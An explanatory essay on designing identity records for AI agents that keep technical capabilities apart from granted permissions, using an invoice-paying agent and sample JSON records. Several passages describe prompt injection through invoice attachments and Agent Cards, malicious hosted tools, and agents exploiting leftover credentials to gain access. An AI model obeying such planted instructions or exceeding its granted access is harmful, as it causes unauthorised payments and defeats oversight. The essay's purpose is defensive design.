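# Recording what an AI agent can do and what it may do

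## What an agent can do and what it may do

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose actions and carry them out through tools or other software. A tool is a function that the model can call, for instance to send an email, query a database or move money. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes many tools as wrappers around programming interfaces that ordinary software already used.

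Agents often deal with systems that hold no information about them, such as a bank's server, a supplier's order desk or another firm's agent. An identity record provides this information as structured data that identifies the agent and states facts about it. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a useful record identifies the agent instance, its operator, the person or process that authorised it, its toolset, the scope of the power it has received and the period for which these details are valid. The record therefore includes information about both what the agent can do (its toolset) and what it may do (the scope of its power).

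A server that receives a request from an agent must establish who sent it (authentication) and whether the sender may do what it asks (authorisation). Both often rely on digital signatures. A signer uses a secret key to compute a signature over a document, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signer signed it and that nobody has altered it since. Authorisation should follow the principle of least privilege: each user and program should have only the permissions its job requires. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues trace this principle to the 1970s in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft (version 0.1) from the Decentralized Identity Foundation. They add that it is harder to apply to agents, because an agent works out how to do a task only while doing it.

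*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. Many organisations do not even give their agents individual credentials. The paper cites figures showing that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. If ten agents share one key, a server cannot tell them apart, so it cannot set separate limits for each.

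### The invoice agent and the four cases

Suppose a firm uses an agent to pay its invoices. The agent reads each invoice, looks up the supplier and calls a payment tool, which accepts transfers of up to €50,000. But the finance department allows the agent to pay only suppliers on a list, up to €500 per payment and €2,000 per day. The grant, which is the signed or stored object that gives the agent this permission, expires after eight hours.

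A capability is something the agent is technically able to do, whether or not anyone allows it. It depends on the model and on technical access, meaning the tools, data and networks the deployment connects the agent to. A permission is an action on a resource that someone with authority over that resource has allowed, within stated limits. Any action is either within the agent's capabilities or not, and either permitted or not, which gives four cases.

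| | The agent may | The agent may not |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent can** | Pay €320 to a listed supplier | Pay €12,000 to an unlisted account |
| **The agent cannot** | Pay €300 to a listed supplier that takes only dollars, when the tool sends only euros | Pay €80,000 to anyone |

An action can move to a different cell even when nothing about the agent has changed. The €320 payment moves one column to the right when the eight hours run out, or when four payments of €500 have used up the day's allowance. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a similar case in finance. A trading agent is licensed to trade on its own under certain assumptions about the market. If a severe disruption breaks those assumptions, the agent's limits should shrink, even though its model, tools and credentials have not changed.

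The €12,000 transfer is the dangerous one because the tool would carry it out. A misread invoice, a forged one, or an instruction that an attacker has hidden in an attachment could trigger it. Only the check that compares the request with the grant would prevent the loss. Bucci and colleagues describe the same gap in a household. An agent that pays someone's bills the day before the due date needs the power to move money, and it could use that power to put the money into a risky venture. They want enforced policy, not just the wording of a prompt, to set the limits, because agents interpret restrictions loosely.

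Ordinary programs had this problem long before agents did. *Paradigm Regained*, a 2003 paper on access control by Miller and Shapiro, uses the example of the card game Solitaire, which needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a game. On the widely used operating systems of the time, it could access everything its user could. It could have searched the user's email and sold what it found without breaking any of the system's rules. The user had never agreed to that, so a setting that lets a program do something is poor evidence that anyone gave it permission.

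No money goes astray with the dollar invoice, but the supplier isn't paid, and a scheduler that reads only permissions will keep sending such invoices to an agent that cannot pay them. *Permity* (Nicol, 2026) opened a discussion of can-do and may-do on an access-control mailing list in August 2026, and one participant, Matt Rice, compared this case to a driver with a green light in front of a raised drawbridge. A failed task can also create new risks. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an undated blog post from the US standards institute, warns that agents may try several paths to a goal and use unexpected tools or data. Staff who want to clear the backlog may also connect a broader tool than the job needs. The invoice then gets paid, but the agent can do more things that it isn't permitted to do.

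The agent is neither able nor permitted to make the €80,000 transfer. The firm should still know that these are two separate limits, because either can change without the other. For example, the tool's supplier might raise the ceiling next month. A permitted action can also change what the agent can do. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which an agent may spend twenty dollars on one isolated, read-only cloud computer for a task. The payment, the amount and the delivery receipt are all in order, but the machine comes with an administrator's credential that can affect outside networks, and nobody approved those powers when approving the purchase.

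### Two meanings of "capability"

"Capability" also has an older meaning in computer security, nearly the opposite of the one above. People who write about agents now use both.

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, uses "capability" to mean technical ability. It sorts capabilities into cognitive ones such as planning, interaction ones such as processing payments, and operational ones such as managing computer systems. But its entry on payments also includes permission, because it describes the agent handling transactions "within authorized limits".

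The older meaning of "capability" comes from operating-system research. Miller and Shapiro trace it to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn on computers that run programs for many users at once. In that design, each computation has a list of capabilities. Each capability points to an object, such as a segment of memory, and indicates whether the computation may read, write to or execute it. A computation cannot access an object that is not on its list. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines a capability in its glossary as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its presenter's right of access to the object named on it.

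Two recent works apply this older meaning to agents. In *AgentCap* (2026), an unforgeable object grants one specific permission, and a gateway verifies the object before forwarding the agent's call to a tool. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes that a capability specify the resource, the allowed operation, the bounds on values, the expiry, any approval required and whether the holder may transfer the capability.

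Suppose an identity record lists "capability: transfers up to €50,000". In the technical sense of "capability", this is a warning about how much the agent could move. In the operating-system sense, it means somebody has approved transfers of that size. If the agent's real limit were €500, a bank that read the entry in the second sense would let through a payment a hundred times that limit.

From here on, "capability" means only technical ability. A "capability claim" is a statement in the record that the agent has or lacks a capability. A "capability token", always written in full, is an operating-system security token that gives its holder permission. It is one of several ways to grant permission.

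Miller and Shapiro use "permission" for what a program may do to objects it can reach directly, and "authority" for all the effects it can cause, including those it causes through other programs. Alan Karp illustrated the difference in Nicol's thread. Only the administrator and the web server have permission to read the file behind a home page, but any visitor can see its contents because the server reads the file and sends them out. Karp added, correctly, that this is a different distinction from can-do and may-do, but it does affect how far a capability extends. If the payment tool writes a ledger entry for each payment, the invoice agent can change the firm's ledger even without direct access to it, so changing the ledger is one of the agent's capabilities.

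### The passport and the visa

Digital certificates are a precedent for keeping different facts about one party in separate documents. A public-key certificate is a signed file that binds an identity to a public key. *An Internet Attribute Certificate Profile for Authorization* (Farrell, Housley and Turner, 2010; RFC 5755) specifies a companion to it, the attribute certificate, which contains no public key. It holds facts such as group membership, role or security clearance. It can identify its holder's public-key certificate by issuer and serial number, so that a server can tell whom the facts are about.

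A public-key certificate has been compared to a passport, which identifies its holder, lasts a long time and should not be trivial to obtain. An attribute certificate is more like an entry visa, because a different authority typically issues it and it expires sooner.

They give two reasons for keeping authorisation out of the identity certificate. First, authorisation often changes faster than identity, and a certificate that contains both is good only for as long as its shortest-lived part. They expect a short-lived attribute certificate to last hours and a public-key certificate to last months, and they note that such a short-lived attribute certificate can be used without a way to revoke it. Second, the issuer of the identity certificate is usually not the authority on what the holder may do, and would have to ask whoever is.

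Both reasons apply to the invoice agent. If its eight-hour grant were part of its identity certificate, the firm would need a new certificate every working day. The body that certifies the agent's identity also has no authority over the firm's bank account.

This precedent doesn't cover capability. Farrell and colleagues separate who someone is from what they may do, but neither fact establishes what that person can do, such as drive a lorry. The same two tests still apply to capability claims. The claim that the payment tool accepts €50,000 stays true until someone changes the tool, which may be months after the grant has lapsed. Whoever built or tested the agent is best placed to make that claim, while only the firm can decide on the permission. Attribute certificates were also not a great practical success. Their 2010 specification called their use on the internet "quite limited" and recommended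 against chains of them because such chains were complex to process. The precedent therefore supports the reasoning, but gives less reason to expect that anyone will adopt the result.

### If the prohibition were perfectly enforced

A sceptic might argue that the distinction is unnecessary if the firm always enforces its limits. Every attempt to send €12,000 to an unlisted account would then fail, so the agent could not make the payment. The same would be true of everything else the agent is forbidden to do, so a single list would cover both what it can do and what it may do.

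Research on capability tokens supports this objection. In Miller and Shapiro's model, a reference to an object inseparably combines its name, permission to access it and the means of doing so. A program without the reference cannot even attempt access. They illustrate the idea with two Unix commands that copy a file. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the program two file names, and because a user might name any of their files, the program needs access to all of them. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's command shell opens the two files and passes them to the program, which needs nothing else. If it ran with only those two open files, it could do exactly what it may do. Rice drew the general conclusion in Nicol's thread that in a pure system of this kind, possession implies authorisation, so there is no unauthorised power.

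The objection holds for such a system. It is also good design advice, since a payment tool that refused anything above €500 would be safer than one that accepts €50,000, and a firm that can get the narrower tool should use it. But Miller and Shapiro complained that the widely used operating systems did not work this way, and an agent's deployment usually spans much more than one operating system.

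Enforcement also fails. NIST cautions that even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may exploit a vulnerability or find leftover credentials to gain wider access. Enforcement can also fail through a legitimate intermediary, as in the standard "confused deputy" example, which Bucci and colleagues retell. Alice may read a log file but not write to it. She uses a compiling service that runs with Bob's permissions and takes an input file and an output file, and she names the log as the output file. The service has permission to write to the log, so every check passes and it overwrites the file, destroying the billing information inside. Alice has therefore caused a change she had no permission to make.

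Enforcement also differs between systems. South notes that agents which operate a browser or a whole computer through its screen bypass the controls in programming interfaces. The payment tool might strictly enforce the invoice agent's €500 limit, while the bank's website applies no such check if an employee has left a session open there. An outside party reading the agent's record knows even less, because it cannot see how well the firm enforces any limit.

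Assessing the risk requires knowing what could happen if the permission check failed, which a list of permissions doesn't show. Suppose two invoice agents are each permitted to transfer up to €500, but one has a payment tool that rejects larger sums and the other has the €50,000 tool. If the check on the amount fails, a single bad transfer could cost at most €500 with the first agent and up to €50,000 with the second. Total losses could be higher still, because the daily limit exists only in the grant. Unless the tool also keeps a running total, it would not stop a second €50,000 transfer. A capability claim should therefore describe what the agent could do without the permission check. For the agent with the larger tool, that is €50,000 per transfer, however reliable the check may be.

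## Deciding what the record states and who states it

No one party knows everything that belongs in an identity record. The company that trained the invoice agent's model can't see the firm's supplier list, and the finance department doesn't know how often the model misreads a scanned invoice. Whoever designs the record has to decide which facts to include and which party to rely on for each.

### Where the idea comes from

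In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed giving each running AI system its own ID. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which an investigator can use to find that plane's maintenance and incident history. The ID consists of an identifier, which is a unique string, and attributes, which can be any information that matters to someone dealing with the system. The ID can contain these attributes or link to them. The identifier refers to an instance, roughly one user's session with the system, because two instances of the same product can behave differently if their users give them different instructions or an attacker hijacks one of them.

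Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest three attributes for a company that runs AI systems to record: a system card (a document that describes the system and its test results), a database of incidents, and, for each instance of a system, the IDs of any instances that created it or that it created. In one of their scenarios, an agent sets up sub-agents with several companies to make scam phone calls, and the police follow the links from a sub-agent's ID back to the original agent and its user. They admit that the police could probably have traced the calls through internet addresses, with more time and effort. They recommend limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people, and they want services to stay open to agents without an ID.

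None of the three attributes is a permission. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) raise permissions only as questions in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper for NIST that was open for comment from 5 February to 2 April 2026. They ask what metadata is essential for an agent's identity, whether that metadata should be fixed or change with each task, and whether to tie the identity to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. Their separate questions on authorisation include how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions the agent will need. The planned project covers agents inside an enterprise but not external agents from untrusted sources.

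Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports more than 600 responses. One was *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) from SpruceID, a digital identity company. SpruceID would record the agent's owning organisation, its hardware and software context, its "authorized capability set" and the chain of delegation back to a responsible legal person. It would also keep the agent's long-lived identity separate from "capabilities" that last for one task or session. SpruceID uses "capabilities" to mean permissions, so its list has no field for what the agent can technically do. Chan and colleagues' list does have one, but it lacks a field for what the agent is permitted to do.

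NIST has since released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis, according to NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" means "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies must now use for AI.) The comments also shaped the ten principles in Booth's (2026) *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

### Nine fields and who can fill them in

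In the table below, the developer builds the model or the agent's software, the deployer (here, the firm) runs the agent, the evaluator tests it, and the resource owner has authority over whatever the agent acts on. The rates of change are rough estimates for the invoice agent.

| Field | Who knows it or decides it | How often it changes | Who needs to see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier and keys | Deployer | Identifier rarely, keys on a schedule | Everyone who deals with the agent |
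| Responsible owner | Deployer | Rarely | Everyone who deals with the agent |
| Model and software version | Developer and deployer | Every few weeks or months | Security staff, evaluators, investigators |
| Capability claims | Developer, tool supplier, evaluator | When the model or a tool changes | Whoever must contain the agent |
| Technical access | Deployer | Whenever staff connect or remove a tool | Security staff, resource owners |
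| Known limits | Evaluator, developer, users | Whenever someone finds one | Users, schedulers, security staff |
| Evidence | Evaluator | With each round of tests | Anyone who relies on a claim |
| Permissions | Resource owner, or a user within their own authority | Every few hours or days | The system that checks requests |
| Validity | Whoever signs | With each signature | Every reader |

Chan and colleagues build the identifier from two strings, one for the system and one for the instance. If someone trains the system further, it gets a new system string linked to the old one. A session keeps its ID when the user reopens it, because its past incidents still matter. An agent that runs for months needs a more durable identifier. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), version 1.0 of an industry project's guidance, recommends a persistent identity for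 the agent's whole life and a separate one for each running instance.

Anyone can copy an identifier, so it doesn't prove which agent is using it. The record therefore also needs a public key. A server can send the agent a random number, ask it to sign the number with its secret key, and check the signature against the public key. Chan and colleagues warn that a lasting identifier also creates a privacy risk, because outside parties could use it to follow an agent from service to service, much as cookies track people across websites.

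The owner field has to name a person or organisation because, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, an agent has no legal standing of its own. For the invoice agent, it should name the firm rather than the clerk the agent is working for, and give a contact who can switch the agent off at night. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), which answers a separate NIST inquiry into agent security, describes firms that fail to distinguish an agent's owner from its user. Private equity firms have let AI assistants log in to document and email systems with a partner's credentials, and insurers have let agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters, so the logs attribute the agents' actions to people.

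For the version field, the developer knows what changed inside the model and the deployer knows which release it is running. The field should also cover the deployer's standing instructions to the model, since new instructions can change what the agent does even when the model stays the same. Version information easily goes out of date. Chan and colleagues observed in April 2024 that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card it had published with the first version, so a link to that card would have led readers to a description of an older model.

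A capability claim usually needs information from several parties. The invoice agent "can transfer €50,000" because its payment tool accepts that amount (which the tool's supplier knows), because the model can fill in the tool's form correctly (which an evaluator can test), and because someone at the firm connected the two. The record should therefore name a source for each claim and mark it as self-declared if it comes from the agent's publisher or attested if another party vouches for it. A publisher that sells the agent has an obvious reason to overstate its useful capabilities and understate its dangerous ones.

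Technical access is easier to record because the deployer's administrators set it up. But a tool that somebody else hosts can change while its name stays the same. The OpenID Foundation cites demonstrations in which a harmless-looking tool, such as a server that supplies a random fact of the day, later began to leak data or manipulate other tools. An entry for a hosted tool should include the date someone last checked the tool. Few people should be able to see this field, since a list of every system the agent can reach would help an intruder.

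Some known limits are firm, such as a payment tool that can send only euros. Others are tendencies, such as misreading handwriting or obeying instructions hidden in an attachment. Users will often notice these tendencies before the evaluator does, but they can't edit the record, so the deployer has to collect their reports. A blank field means only that nobody has reported a limit.

The evidence field identifies the test behind a claim, including who ran it, on which version, and when. A signature can't replace this field, because a verifiable ID can still contain its author's mistakes. Chan and colleagues treat an ID as verifiable if nobody altered it in transit, its stated author wrote it, and it belongs to the instance presenting it. Even a sound test may be hard to apply, because the evaluator's invoices may be very different from the firm's.

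Permission is the only field that someone decides rather than finds out. The IT staff who connect the payment tool can give the agent the means to pay, but they have no authority over the money. Permission also depends on the user. The Coalition for Secure AI separates an agent's own rights from those it exercises on behalf of someone else, and requires that delegation never give the agent more rights than that person has. If a clerk may propose payments for two cost centres, an agent working for the clerk may propose payments for those two at most.

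When a record has several signers, each should set an expiry date for their own statements, because they can't promise how long anyone else's will remain valid.

### One document or two

The firm shouldn't put all nine fields in one file with one signature, for the same two reasons that authorisation should stay out of an identity certificate: it has a different author and a shorter life. The signer of a single file would vouch for entries that belong to someone else, and a reader who later found a false entry couldn't tell whether the signer made the mistake or copied it.

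The gap in lifetimes may be wider for agents than for certificates. The OpenID Foundation recommends that the tokens agents present expire within minutes for most operations. If each token lasted five minutes, an agent would need 96 of them for an eight-hour day, and no evaluator will re-sign its test results 96 times a day. The firm would have to sign the whole file itself, and the file would lose the evaluator's signature, which was the reason to believe the capability claims.

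Readers of the record also need different information. The payment system needs the €500 limit, but a supplier doesn't, and a dishonest supplier who knew the limit could send several false invoices for €499 each. The firm's security team needs the full list of connected tools, which the supplier has no reason to see either.

These differences favour splitting the record into two separately signed parts. The capability part holds what people find out about the agent (its version, capabilities, technical access, limits and evidence), and the permission part holds what the resource owner decides. Each part carries the agent's identifier and its own dates. The Coalition for Secure AI also calls identity and authorisation "deliberately decoupled". Its central register of agents stores identifiers, versions, owners, lifecycle state and risk tier, while payment limits sit in a policy that the payment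 system enforces. Its wording is less careful, because it uses "what it can do" for what authorisation policy decides, which is what the agent may do.

One combined document still has advantages. It needs one signature, one format and one check, and no one can separate the grant from the capability part in transit. Suppose the two are separate, and finance reads the capability part for an invoice agent whose tool has a €500 limit and approves a grant for it. If the grant identifies the agent only as "invoice agent", a careless or hostile intermediary could attach it to the agent whose tool has a €50,000 limit. An agent could also present its grant and leave out a capability part that would make the reader wary.

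To prevent the mix-up, the permission part should include the agent's full identifier and a hash of the capability part. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. The grant is then valid only for that agent and that version of its capability part. A reader who receives the grant alone can see that another part exists and refuse to proceed without it. However, every update to the capability part invalidates the current grant. This is a small drawback for a grant that lasts eight hours, and arguably a benefit, since finance approved payments by an agent with a particular set of tools and should review that approval if the tools change.

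The argument from audience is the weakest of the three, because some formats let the holder of a single signed document reveal certain fields and hide others. This doesn't affect the arguments from authorship and lifetime, but both are much weaker when a firm builds and tests its own agent and shows the record only to its own systems. Such a firm could reasonably use one document and replace it every day. Many of the enterprise agents in NIST's project may be built and used this way. The case for splitting the record into two parts is strongest for agents that deal with outsiders, and the project has put off work on those.

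### Where to put the permission

The permission part can contain the permission itself, point to a grant that someone else stores, or give only an upper bound.

With an embedded permission, the payment system can read the limits and check the signature without contacting anyone, so it keeps working when the firm's servers are down. SpruceID favours this approach and wants agents to carry their permissions as signed credentials that other organisations can check independently. However, an embedded permission is hard to cancel. If finance issues the eight-hour grant at 08:00 and withdraws it at 11:00, a payment system that reads only the document will accept it until 16:00, and the agent could spend whatever remained of the day's €2,000.

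A record that uses a pointer contains the number of a grant, which the payment system looks up. Withdrawing the grant takes effect at the next lookup, and only those with the right to query the grant can see its limits. But every payment depends on the firm's server, and each lookup reveals to that server where the agent is trying to act. The only safe response to a failed lookup is to refuse the payment, because an attacker could otherwise use a cancelled grant by blocking the lookup.

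Some conditions don't fit in a signed document because they depend on facts that change. The Coalition for Secure AI gives its own example of an invoice agent, which may pay an approved supplier up to 5,000 when it acts for an accounts-payable analyst and its risk score is below 70. That score can change within minutes. The €2,000 daily limit has a similar problem, since the document can state the limit but not how much the agent has already spent. The payment system is the natural place to keep the running total this requires.

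An upper bound is a statement such as "this agent is never allowed to pay more than €1,000 at a time", with the actual grant held elsewhere. It changes rarely and reveals less than the exact limit, but a supplier with a €3,000 invoice would still know to send it to a person. The bound stays true if finance lowers the real limit from €500 to €300. If finance raises the limit to €1,200 and forgets to update the bound, the outdated bound will cause some needless refusals. A reader could also mistake the bound for a permission and approve a €900 payment that exceeds the real limit. The bound therefore needs an unambiguous name, and no system should approve a payment based on it.

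For the invoice agent, a pointer is better if the payment system can reach the firm's server reliably, because payments are hard to reverse and quick cancellation is worth the extra lookup. If the payment system can't depend on that connection, an embedded grant is suitable as long as it expires soon. Eight hours is rather long for such a grant, so the firm could reduce the possible overspend by issuing several shorter grants a day, each for part of the €2,000. An upper bound can be added for outsiders, but it can't replace the pointer or the embedded grant.

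### Whether to publish dangerous capabilities

The bank should know about the €50,000 ceiling so that it could put its own cap on the account or ask for a second approval above €500. A record that listed only harmless abilities would leave out the ones that other people most need to prepare for. Chan and colleagues similarly point out that someone who knew an agent was unusually easy to attack might review its actions or refuse to deal with it.

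The same entries help an attacker. A fraudster choosing where to send a forged invoice would prefer the agent with the €50,000 tool, and would learn how to exploit it from a note that it obeys instructions hidden in attachments. Leaving the €50,000 ceiling out of the record achieves little if the tool's supplier prints it in a public manual, as it may well do. But a weakness that only the evaluator has found is worth hiding, at least until somebody fixes it.

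Chan and colleagues suggest showing different fields to different parties, and they distinguish those who deal with the agent directly from those who receive its ID some other way, such as auditors and regulators. They also note that a recipient can pass information on, deliberately or by accident, and that a data breach can expose it to everyone. If each firm decides for itself what to hide, and blanks out a field only when its contents are alarming, readers can infer from the blank that there is something alarming behind it. A rule that withholds the same fields for every agent of a given type avoids this.

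A coarse public label warns strangers to be careful without telling them how to attack. The Coalition for Secure AI, for example, rates agents as low or high on both capability and risk, and puts financial operations in the group that is high on both, which has the strictest controls. The bank needs more detail, because the agent with the €500 tool and the one with the €50,000 tool would get the same label. The firm should publish the label, give the exact ceiling to the bank and to whoever runs the payment system, and disclose unrepaired weaknesses only to the people who can repair or guard against them.

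This works because the firm knows who has to contain its invoice agent. It works much less well for an agent that can, say, find and exploit flaws in other people's software, because anyone with a server on the internet might need the warning and no deployer could list them all. Only a public statement would reach them, and it should name the ability but not the technique. The deployer may not know about such an ability, since it comes from the model, so the developer or an evaluator has to state it.

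### The invoice agent's record

The layout below follows no published standard. It shortens the key and the hashes and leaves out the signatures themselves. The capability part comes first:

```json
{
  "part": "capability",
  "agent": "example-firm:invoice-agent-7",
  "public_key": "b41f...",
  "owner": "Example Firm Ltd, IT duty desk",
  "version": {"model": "model-x-2026-08", "software": "3.2"},
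  "access": ["read invoices", "read supplier list", "call payment tool"],
  "can": {"action": "transfer", "payee": "any",
          "max_eur_each": 50000, "max_eur_day": "none",
          "source": "payment tool supplier", "status": "attested"},
  "cannot": ["send currencies other than EUR"],
  "evidence": "test-report-118, hash 9c1e...",
  "issued": "2026-11-02",
  "expires": "2027-02-02",
  "signed_by": "Example Firm IT"
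}
```

The `part` line identifies the kind of statement for software, so that nobody mistakes a capability for a permission. `agent` is the identifier, and `public_key` lets a server test whether the agent presenting the record holds the matching secret key. `owner` gives the organisation responsible for the agent and the desk that can stop it. `version` lists the model and the agent's software release, 3.2, which includes the firm's standing instructions.

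`access` lists what the firm has connected. The `can` entry is the capability claim. It says that, with no permission check in place, the agent can pay any payee up to €50,000 a transfer. `none` after `max_eur_day` means that the tool has no daily ceiling, which a reader might not guess if the line were missing. `source` names the party behind the claim, and `status` marks the claim as attested because the tool's supplier vouches for it and is a different company from the agent's publisher. `cannot` holds the limit that prevents payment of the dollar invoice.

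`evidence` points to a test report and includes its hash, so that nobody can replace the report with a more favorable one. The `issued` and `expires` lines make this part valid for three months. The IT department must check everything again when that period ends, or earlier if the model or a tool changes. `signed_by` names the IT department because only the deployer can confirm that this model and these tools are running together. The department's signature confirms where the supplier's claim came from, but the supplier remains responsible for the claim being true.

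The permission part is a separate file. It is the grant itself, so the payment system can receive it from the agent or fetch it from the firm's server by its number:

```json
{
  "part": "permission",
  "grant": "2026-11-20-a",
  "agent": "example-firm:invoice-agent-7",
  "capability_part": "hash 51d0...",
  "may": {"action": "transfer", "payee": "supplier-list-12",
          "max_eur_each": 500, "max_eur_day": 2000},
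  "valid_from": "2026-11-20T08:00Z",
  "valid_until": "2026-11-20T16:00Z",
  "signed_by": "Example Firm Finance"
}
```

`part` again gives the type. `grant` is the number finance would use to cancel this permission, and `agent` repeats the identifier from the capability part. `capability_part` contains that file's hash, which ties the grant to the agent as it stood when finance approved it. The `may` entry mirrors `can` so that a person can compare them line by line. It has a numbered supplier list instead of any payee, €500 instead of €50,000, and €2,000 a day instead of no ceiling. `valid_from` and `valid_until` are eight hours apart, and the Z marks universal time so that servers in different countries agree on when the grant ends.

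The last line, `signed_by`, names the finance department, which must hold its own signing key. If one IT administrator keeps both keys, that person can connect a new tool and also approve payments with it, so the second signature adds no independent check.

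## Choosing a record format

The invoice agent's two-part record follows no published standard, so no other firm's software can read it. If the bank and the suppliers already support some format, the firm would do better to use that one. Several formats for describing agents now exist, but none can hold everything in both parts. "Capability" also has a different meaning in nearly every format.

### The A2A Agent Card

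The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol lets one agent hand a task to another. An agent describes itself in an Agent Card, a JSON file at a fixed path on its web domain, which other agents can read before they send it work. Google released A2A in April 2025, and it now belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide on the foundation's website, dates the final text of version 1.0 to 12 March 2026. Version 1.0.1 followed in May, according to *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* by AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds identity and directory services for agents.

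Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, count 14 fields in a version 1.0 card, eight of them required. A card for the invoice agent might include these:

```json
{
  "name": "Invoice agent",
  "version": "3.2",
  "provider": {"organization": "Example Firm Ltd",
               "url": "https://example.com"},
  "capabilities": {"streaming": true, "pushNotifications": false},
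  "skills": [{
    "id": "pay-invoice",
    "name": "Pay invoices",
    "description": "Reads supplier invoices and pays them.",
    "tags": ["invoices", "payments"]
  }],
  "securityRequirements": [
    {"schemes": {"firm_login": {"list": ["invoices.submit"]}}}
  ]
}
```

The example leaves out the agent's overall description, its network addresses, the media types it accepts and the details of the login method.

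The `capabilities` field is the one most likely to mislead, because it describes features of the connection rather than the agent's technical abilities or permissions. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for version 1 of the protocol, lists four things the field can contain: whether the agent can stream an answer in pieces, whether it can notify a client as a long task progresses, which protocol extensions it supports, and whether it offers a fuller card to callers who have logged in. These entries are the easiest part of the card to test, and clients can hold an agent to them. Ghumare calls the field a promise, because an agent whose card doesn't offer push notifications must answer a request for them with a specific error. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* treats an inaccurate `streaming` entry as a contract violation.

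The actual capability claims are in `skills`, which the agent's publisher writes. Google Cloud's reference calls skills "largely a descriptive concept" and defines them as behaviours the agent is likely to succeed at. The description "Reads supplier invoices and pays them" fits an agent whose payment tool has a €500 limit as well as one whose tool has a €50,000 limit. A supplier might also take it to mean that the firm has authorised payment of its invoice, when the firm has only described what the agent does.

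In the second part of his guide, Ghumare points out that A2A gives skills no defined meaning, so a client has to match tasks to agents by asking a model or keeping its own table. A model that reads a stranger's text can also be deceived by it. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe cards that exaggerate an agent's skills or contain instructions aimed at the model choosing an agent. One example is a weather assistant that also offers cryptocurrency transactions. When they had nine language models screen 260 synthetic cards, individual models caught between 25.8% and 92.3% of the attacks, so a client's safety depends heavily on which model it uses. They also probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 published cards. That count excludes cards that firms exchange privately, but public use of the format was evidently still rare.

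The `securityRequirements` field concerns the caller's permissions, not the agent's. Google Cloud's reference describes it as the requirements "for contacting the agent". In the example, `invoices.submit` is a scope (a named permission) that a supplier's agent needs before it can send an invoice. A bank would be wrong to read it as the invoice agent's own permission. The mistake would be more serious with a scope like `payments.write`, which looks like permission to make payments.

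A skill can have its own security requirements, but AGNTCY classes these as declarative only. An A2A request has no field that names the skill the caller wants, so the receiving agent has to infer it from the message text. Under the protocol, each implementer decides what a caller may do and what happens when an agent pauses a task to ask for authorisation.

The card has no field for what the agent itself may do, and no expiry date. It also omits the model and the connected tools by design, because A2A, as Ghumare explains, treats the other agent as opaque. That suits a firm that wants to hide its list of tools from suppliers, but the bank needs the €50,000 ceiling. The firm could define a protocol extension that contains the figure and include it only in the fuller card for logged-in callers. The bank's software would have to support that extension, because an ordinary A2A client couldn't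 interpret the figure. Publishers can sign their cards, but Guirao Aguilera and colleagues stress that a correctly signed card can still contain false claims.

### Skills from a shared list

The Open Agentic Schema Framework (OASF) replaces free-text skills with entries from a shared list. AGNTCY's *Open Agentic Schema Framework* describes a central record that publishers can annotate with skills and domains and extend with modules. The blog post *Understanding AGNTCY* gives a sample record for an agent that audits cloud security. The record's skills include `security_privacy/secret_leak_detection`, number 803, and its domains include `technology/security/data_security`. Ordinary software can search for skill 803 without needing a model to interpret a publisher's description.

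The skills are capability claims, but a skill number doesn't include any limits, so the €500 tool and the €50,000 tool would share one. AGNTCY's *ADS Records* introduces a sample record for an agent "capable of sending and receiving emails", which also doesn't specify whose mailbox the agent may use. The domains give only the subject area, and the modules can hold either capabilities or permissions, depending on who designs them.

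A listing in AGNTCY's directory also doesn't show that an agent has been tested. The directory server checks each record against the schema and rejects any skill, domain or module that the schema doesn't define, according to AGNTCY's *Records Validation*, which lists versions 0.7.0, 0.8.0 and 1.0.0 as supported. A record that lists skill 803 passes this check because the schema defines that skill, even if the agent has never found a leaked secret. AGNTCY's *Records and Validation* adds that the publisher chooses the record's name and the directory doesn't verify it, so a record called `example-bank.com/agent` may have no connection with the bank.

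The same strictness makes the format harder to extend. If the firm designed a module for payment ceilings, a directory would reject records that used it until the directory's operator added the module to the schema.

OASF does have one feature the invoice agent's record needs. The directory identifies each record by a hash of its contents, and the finance department could put that hash in the `capability_part` line of its grant.

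### Claims in a login token

OpenID Connect is the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons. A login service gives a website an ID token, a signed file that identifies the user. The standard builds on OAuth 2.0, which lets a person give a program access to an account, limited by scopes. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes additional token fields for agents. It is one author's proposal, not an OpenID Foundation standard.

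The proposal does better than the Agent Card at separating what an agent can do from what it may do. The `agent_capabilities` field lists capability names. Permissions are in `delegation_chain`, where each step records who delegated to whom, when, and with which scopes. The `delegation_constraints` field can hold limits such as a maximum duration. Other fields identify the model, the provider and the running instance.

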